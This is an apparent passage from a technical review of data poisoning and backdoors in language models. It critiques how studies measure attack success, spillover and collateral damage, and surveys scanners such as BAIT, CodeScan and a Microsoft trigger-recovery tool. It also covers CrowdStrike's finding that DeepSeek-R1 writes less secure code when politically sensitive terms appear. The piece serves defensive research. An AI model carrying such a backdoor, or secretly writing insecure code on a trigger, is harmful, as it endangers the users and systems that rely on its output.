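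| Model | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Alice's alerts missed, Llama | Alice's alerts missed, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean-tuned control | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

The poisoned Llama scores 13 points lower than the control, and the poisoned Qwen about 3 points lower. A security team that compared the poisoned model only with the original would miss this loss, because they would see accuracy rise more than fourfold.

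The control also changes the estimate of the attack's success. Both poisoned models missed every alert from Alice, but the clean-tuned Qwen also missed 71% of them and the clean-tuned Llama missed 20%. The poison therefore raised the miss rate by 29 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Llama.

Karlsen and Eilertsen call the result "a perfect, reliable backdoor", but their figures don't establish that. The original Qwen's accuracy and the poisoned models' accuracy add up to exactly 100%, as they would if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious, the original Qwen labelled every alert malicious, and both poisoned models labelled every alert benign. A model that labels everything benign would be a useless classifier with no backdoor, because it would miss everyone's malicious alerts, not just Alice's.

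The same arithmetic casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that Qwen had an inherent difficulty with Alice's alerts. If the clean-tuned Qwen missed 71% of malicious alerts from every user, those misses alone would lower its accuracy by about 12 points, close to its actual shortfall of 14 points from a perfect score.

The poisoned models' miss rate on malicious alerts from other users would settle the question, but the study does not report it. A miss rate near the control's would be evidence of a backdoor, and one near 100% would mean a general collapse. The difference is hard to see in accuracy because most of the alerts were benign, so a model that never raises an alarm still gets a good score.

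### Spillover to other tasks

The spillover rate is the share of non-targeted inputs on which the attacker's behaviour appears. *PoisonForge* measures it alongside the attack success rate and general performance. The study fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmless examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples for one targeted task. In the main experiment, that task was writing a poem from a title. The attack used no trigger, and each poisoned answer contained either a chosen term, such as "Guatemala", or any term from a category, such as the countries of Central America.

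The researchers gave each model 500 targeted prompts and 500 prompts from 50 harmless tasks that were not in its training data, then searched the answers for the terms. Across 16 versions of the attack, the average success rate was 38.8%. With the version that worked best on each model, the success rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models. The average spillover rate was 0.47%, and scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions changed by an average of 1.0 percentage point.

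The attack's success rate averaged 57.7% when each poisoned answer contained a fixed term five times, and 26.0% when it contained the term once. The attack was less successful on two other targeted tasks, expanding a summary into a story (22.0%) and writing a story around given facts (12.3%). Model size had little effect.

The training method mattered even more. On three models, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time when the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 4.7% of the time when they trained all the parameters. They suggest that full training dilutes the poison, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, so we can't tell which difference caused the gap. Either way, a control would be misleading if its training settings differed from the poisoned model's.

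### Testing the claim of low spillover

The abstract's claim that spillover "remains below 0.5%" is true of the average over all 12 models but not of every model. Spillover was 1.38% for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.33% for Mistral-7B and 0.74% for Yi-1.5-9B, and the highest rate for any single version of the attack was 6.6%, or about one answer in 15. The averages also include versions that barely worked and so had little effect to spill over. An attacker would choose a strong version, so the relevant spillover rate is the one for that version.

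Before fine-tuning, the models never used the terms on the harmless tasks, so the researchers conclude that the poison caused all the spillover. A model fine-tuned on clean data would be a better baseline, since the 1,000 harmless examples might also have taught the models to mention years or countries.

A bigger problem is that the targeted tasks have no baseline. One of the chosen terms is "birds", and an unpoisoned model asked for a poem will sometimes mention birds, so some of the measured success for that term is probably not due to poisoning. The researchers found higher success rates for terms common in web text and suggest that such terms are easier to elicit, but the same pattern could appear if unpoisoned models also use those terms more often.

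The claim about general performance has a similar gap. *PoisonForge* requires a successful attack to leave the model's answers on harmless tasks about as good as those of a model trained only on clean data. But its appendix compares the poisoned models only with the original models, not with models tuned on clean data. The appendix also tests only one version of the attack, which repeated the year 1997.

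In that comparison, nine of the 12 models scored slightly lower on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and nine scored slightly higher on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Ten poems about 1997 are unlikely to have taught a model science, so the gains probably came from the other fine-tuning data or from chance. If clean fine-tuning raised a score by two points and the poison lowered it by one, the published comparison would show a gain of one point. The results therefore make a large loss unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

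### Spillover in code

*PoisonForge* does not test code and leaves that to future work. Its spillover rate would need changes to be useful for code. One is that the evaluator has to subtract the control's rate on the same tasks, because clean models rarely write "Guatemala" in an unrelated answer but do write vulnerable code.

Second, the spillover rate should cover only tasks in which the flaw is possible. Suppose an attacker targets the certificate checks of one networking library. An evaluator tests the poisoned model on 1,000 other tasks, 50 of which require an encrypted connection through a different library, and the model skips the certificate check in 10 of those 50. The spillover rate is 1% across all the tasks but 20% across those in which the flaw is possible. Adding more tasks with no certificate to check, such as writing a sorting function, would lower the first figure and make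 the attack seem better contained than it is.

An evaluator who searches only for the exact text in the poisoned examples can miss some of the attacker's behaviour. When the poisoned examples contained seven different years, the models wrote an average of 39. A code model may likewise generalise from one insecure line to other forms of the same weakness.

### How two benchmarks score the harms

Fu and colleagues compare each of 22 poisoned models with a clean model that they trained in the same way. In one of their attacks, the trigger makes the model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Trump. They calculate two scores:

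attack success = f(trigger) − f(clean)

stealthiness = 1 − |f(no trigger) − f(clean)|

Here f is the share of answers that mention the name. Both scores use the same figure for the clean model, so they don't separate out any effect the trigger has on an unpoisoned model.

A high stealthiness score can mean either that an attack was well hidden or that it failed. Stealthiness was 99.3% for Qwen-1.5-14B, where attack success was 81.9%, and 99.4% for Yi-1.5-9B, where attack success was 0.7%. The benchmark multiplies the two measures into an overall score, but stealthiness is usually so close to 100% that the overall score is almost the same as attack success.

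Stealthiness here does not measure competence, just as clean accuracy does not in the German experiment. The term can be confusing because other researchers, as Fendley and colleagues found, use it for poison that is hard to detect or for a small poison rate.

In a separate check on three models, GPT-4o-mini compared their answers with the preferred answers in the original dataset, which gives some evidence about answer quality. The clean Qwen-1.5-14B won on helpfulness 58% of the time, while the version poisoned to mention Trump won only 26%. Llama-3-8B fell from 71% to between 49% and 56%, depending on which name it was poisoned to mention. The check measures side effects when the trigger is present, not general degradation. GPT-4o-mini may also have marked answers down for mentioning Trump where he was irrelevant, in which case the drop would reflect the attack working as intended rather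 than a loss of ability.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports attack success rates with and without the trigger, for both the poisoned models and the original, untuned model. Its results for Mistral-7B-Instruct show why a single rate is not enough. In an attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, the poisoned versions complied 88.9% of the time with the trigger, averaged over five kinds of trigger, but the original model already complied 83.2% of the time with the trigger.

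Without the trigger, the poisoned versions complied 57.6% of the time and the original 84.5%. The backdoor effect relative to the original is therefore about 33 points, of which 27 come from the poisoned versions refusing more often without the trigger. A likely reason for the extra refusals is that the researchers' recipe for this attack also pairs harmful requests that lack the trigger with safe answers. A control trained on those safe answers alone would show how much of the change came from them and how much from the poison.

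A defence can itself degrade a model's general performance, which Li and colleagues measure by perplexity in their tests of defences. Pruning half of the parameters in Llama-2-7B-Chat cut the success rate of a refusal-triggering backdoor from 84.1% to 27.2%, but it also raised perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9. Pruning would look like a good repair if they had reported only the attack success rate.

### Reading the results

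The table gives the most likely diagnosis for each pattern. Each cell compares the poisoned model with the clean-tuned control unless otherwise noted. "Same" means an equivalence test has ruled out any difference large enough to matter.

| Functional rate on ordinary tasks | Vulnerability rate on targeted inputs | Vulnerability rate on other security-sensitive inputs | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
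| Lower | Same | Same | General degradation |
| Same | Higher | Same | Targeted security failure |
| Same | Higher only with the trigger | Same without the trigger | Backdoor |
| Same | Higher, also with near misses | Same | Targeted failure or backdoor with a broad scope |
| Same | Higher | Higher by a similar amount | Insecure code whatever the task |
| Lower | Higher | Same | Both harms |
| Lower only with the trigger | Same | Same | Backdoor that makes the output useless |
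| Lower than the original, same as the control | Same | Same | Damage from fine-tuning, not from the poison |
| Same | Same | Same | No measurable effect of the poison |

Real results will often fall between these rows. For example, a clear difference on the targeted inputs and an uncertain one elsewhere could mean either a targeted failure or insecure code of every kind, and only testing more tasks can show which. None of the patterns rules out emergent misalignment, which needs separate tests of general behaviour.

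Repeating the experiment at several poison rates can help with unclear cases. Fendley and colleagues describe plotting attack success and clean performance against the poison rate. If the vulnerability rate on targeted inputs jumps at a poison rate that leaves the functional rate unchanged, general degradation can't have caused the targeted failure.

### What a study should report

Readers can check a diagnosis for themselves if the study gives at least:

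- the poison count and poison rate, both overall and among examples of the targeted kind of task
- how the researchers built the control, and how many times they trained each kind of model
- the number of tasks, programs, working programs and vulnerable working programs for all three models, on each group of inputs
- for a backdoor, the control's results with the trigger as well as without it
- the spillover rate above the control's, for the strongest attack as well as on average, on tasks where the flaw is possible
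- separate results for each type of weakness, with the method of detecting it and an estimate of how often that method is wrong
- the largest loss of performance that would still count as no change, chosen before the experiment
- the result for each task, so that others can compare the models task by task

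## Testing a model that may or may not have been poisoned

Most people receive a language model already trained, with no clean-tuned control to compare it with. They don't know whether anyone poisoned its training data or what the trigger would be. They can still test the model, but they can conclude less from the results than researchers who planted the poison themselves can.

### What a clean test result proves

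Suppose a tester gives the model 300 prompts and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 prompts, the limit is about 1%. It applies only to prompts like those the tester used. If none of them contained the trigger, the test does not show how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

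Random testing is a poor way to find a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts will miss it 99% of the time. A tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Since clean models also write a lot of vulnerable code, one more insecure program among 3 million wouldn't stand out.

### BAIT: looking for the attacker's output

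A scanner can avoid searching for the trigger if a backdoor leaves traces that are visible without it. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that looks for the attacker's output instead.

In a typical backdoor, all the poisoned examples have the same answer, such as a fixed sentence. Training on them teaches the model to predict each token of that sentence from the ones before it, to some extent even when the trigger is missing. BAIT tests for this by adding the same token to the end of 20 harmless prompts and comparing the model's continuations, then repeating the process for the other tokens in the vocabulary. After most tokens, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt, but after the first token of the attacker's sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence whatever the prompt.

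This makes the search manageable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible first tokens but 32,000⁷ possible sequences of seven tokens.

Shen and colleagues tested the scanner BAIT on 153 models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods they adapted. ROC-AUC is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The study mainly covers backdoors with one fixed response.

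Insecure code is less uniform, because the model fits the flaw into a different program each time. Filenames and variable names change, so BAIT may not detect the repetition. BAIT can also raise false alarms, because harmless code is often repetitive. For example, a clean model may list the months of the year after the token "month", whatever the prompt.

### CodeScan: looking for repeated insecure code

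*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to code with a scanner called CodeScan. The paper will appear at the security conference CCS 2026.

The tester names a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 unfinished programs that stop just before the security-sensitive line. CodeScan adds one token at a time, as BAIT does, and collects the tested model's continuations. It then compares the structure of the code line by line, ignoring details such as variable names and constants. If one structure clearly dominates, another language model (GPT-5-mini in the main tests) checks whether that code contains the named vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan reports the tested model as poisoned.

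Yan and colleagues tested 117 models, 90 of them poisoned. They used four published attacks, with and without triggers, and three types of vulnerability. The vulnerabilities were cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a missing certificate check (CWE-295), and exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) by opening a service to every network connection on the machine.

The CodeScan abstract reports a detection accuracy of more than 97%. In the detailed results, CodeScan flagged all 90 poisoned models and two of the 27 clean ones, so it classified 115 of the 117 models correctly (98.3%). For three of the poisoned models, the code it flagged wasn't the attacker's. Counting those as errors lowers the accuracy to 95.7%.

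The table compares four methods on the 111 models with 7 billion parameters. The F1 scores are for the poisoned models, averaged over the three vulnerabilities.

| Method | F1 score | Clean models flagged | Average scan time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAIT | 0.17 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT, with a language model checking its findings | 0.31 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| Language model alone | 0.96 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
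| CodeScan | 0.98 | 2 of 27 | 1.0 hour |

BAIT scored low partly because it cannot distinguish insecure code from harmless repetition, which this task requires. Adding a language model removed its false alarms, but BAIT still missed most of the poisoned models.

More surprisingly, a language model that simply read the continuations and looked for a shared vulnerability did almost as well as CodeScan (third row). Comparing code structure mainly saves time, because it leaves the language model far less to read.

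### What an alarm from CodeScan means

CodeScan can find only the types of vulnerability that the tester names, so a tester who doesn't think of weak password storage won't find a model poisoned to write code that stores passwords badly. When Yan and colleagues tried two more types, path traversal and the unsafe loading of data files, CodeScan found all six poisoned models.

The prompts also suited the attacks unusually well. They came from the same published collection as the poisoned data, so they stopped at the kind of line the attacker had targeted. Someone testing an unknown model would have to guess which libraries and tasks to try. The study doesn't show how much worse CodeScan would do with less suitable prompts or an unfamiliar attack.

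Scanning for more types of vulnerability produces more false alarms. Two false alarms in 27 clean models is a rate of 7.4%, although with so few models the true rate could be from about 1% to 24%. If each scan had a 7.4% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a clean model scanned for ten types would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm.

How strongly an alarm suggests poisoning also depends on how common poisoned models are. Suppose one of the 1,000 models on a website is poisoned. At the same false alarm rate, scanning each model for one type of vulnerability would flag about 74 clean models along with the poisoned one. An alarm would then be a reason to examine a model more closely, but only weak evidence of poisoning.

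Clean models can also write insecure code. Yan and colleagues' clean models often wrote code that opened a service to every network connection, probably because tutorials do the same. This counts as a vulnerability, so they told GPT-5-mini to ignore its most common form. Unlike someone testing a single unknown model, they could tell that poisoning hadn't caused it, because they had clean models and knew what the attacker's code looked like.

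### Looking for poison in the training data

A developer who still has the training data can search it for poison, but this may be harder. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three detection methods on 1,200 training examples. In 5% to 20% of them, insecure code had replaced secure code, as in the trigger-free experiments by Cotroneo and colleagues.

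Two of the methods use the trained model's internal representation of each example. Spectral signature analysis looks for examples that lie unusually far along the main directions in which the representations vary. Activation clustering divides the representations into two groups, in the hope that the poisoned examples end up in one of them. The third method runs the static analyser Semgrep on the code.

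None of the three detection methods reliably identified poisoned examples. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures, 0.40 for activation clustering and 0.70 for Semgrep. At a poison rate of 5%, Semgrep found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and also flagged 80 clean ones. Its accuracy was 91%, lower than the 95% it would have scored by flagging nothing.

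The methods also raised false alarms. Semgrep flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples in the clean dataset, and one version of activation clustering flagged about 61% of the dataset.

These results are compatible with CodeScan's because CodeScan examines models, while Improta's methods examine data. A poisoned example without a trigger looks like any other insecure program, and ordinary training data contains plenty of those. A model trained on many such examples may repeat the same flaw across prompts, and CodeScan looks for this repetition. CodeScan also has the advantage of being given the vulnerability to look for.

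The studies differ in other ways too. Improta used a small dataset and small models, two of which had about 220 million parameters, so the same methods might perform differently with larger models and datasets.

### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner that Microsoft presented in February 2026 tries to recover the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. When the researchers prompted such a model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, it often reproduced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

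The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way, each with different sampling settings, and picks out strings that keep recurring. It then adds each string to ordinary prompts and measures the effect. The model tends to process a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also changes the output and makes it less varied.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

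In the results summarised by *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of six models with a backdoor for insecure code. By the formula for clean test results, no false alarms in 13 models is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%.

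Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't test a model available only through an online service. It works best on backdoors with a fixed response, and less well on those that produce insecure code, because the code varies and the signals are weaker. It may also miss some other kinds of backdoor, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also has nothing to recover if a model writes insecure code for one kind of task without a trigger.

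Triggers based on meaning may also be harder to recover than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only one step of the scanner with a single sampling setting, so it doesn't show how often the full scanner would fail.

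In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a newer method that examines only a fine-tuned model's parameters, without running the model, and ranks the tokens most likely to belong to a trigger. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but the method was less reliable when the models had been trained to hide the trigger.

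### DeepSeek-R1 and political topics

A tester who suspects a particular trigger can give the model the same tasks with and without that trigger and compare the results. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, wrote 50 coding tasks and paired each with 121 versions of the instructions that precede a task. One version had no added context. Others added context unrelated to the task, telling the model that it was writing code for a certain kind of organisation, sometimes in a certain place or run by a certain group. CrowdStrike sent each combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

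In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when its instructions contained no politically sensitive terms. The rate rose to 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

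The evidence for the Tibet result is weaker than the total of 30,250 prompts suggests, because each version of the instructions produced only 250 responses. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, and all the responses are independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 versions to compare with the original, we would expect three or four such differences even if none of the added context mattered. CrowdStrike gives no p-values and mentions no correction for the number of comparisons. Chance is a less convincing explanation, though, if politically sensitive terms account for most of the significant results, because chance differences would be no more likely for those terms than for others.

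The comparison also changes two things at once, because the Tibet prompt mentions both Tibet and an industrial control system. Mentioning the system might affect the code wherever the system is. A better control would mention the same system without a location, but CrowdStrike doesn't report a rate for that prompt.

CrowdStrike also tested other models, including two open models from Western companies. It published their vulnerability rates only without the added context, so readers can't check whether the political terms affected those models less.

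A language model scored all the code. Its accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91% on 85 responses that a person also scored. But generated code can contain words from the instructions, such as "Tibet", and if those words made the scoring model more likely to label code vulnerable, some of the difference would come from the scoring.

The political terms may also have made the model's code worse in general, not just less secure. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a financial institution in Tibet contained a hard-coded secret and wasn't valid PHP. CrowdStrike didn't report how often the programs worked, so its results don't rule this out.

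### From a measured failure to its cause

Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that anyone poisoned DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which affected its code. This would be an accidental form of emergent misalignment.

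There is some evidence that the model treats these groups differently. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer, while Western models almost always wrote the code. But the refusals and the insecure code could have separate causes. The model might also have learned the association from web pages where these topics happened to appear near poor code.

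Retraining the model without the suspected examples would test whether they caused the difference. That requires the training data and, for a model of this size, a great deal of computing power. Even if the difference disappeared, the experiment wouldn't show whether someone had added those examples on purpose. Evidence for that would have to come from records of where the data came from and who had changed it.

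A company can often decide whether to use a coding assistant without knowing why it writes insecure code. CrowdStrike recommends testing an assistant in the environment where it will work, because general benchmarks may not include the conditions that make its code less secure. A bank in Tibet, for example, would test the assistant with the instructions and code that its programmers will use.
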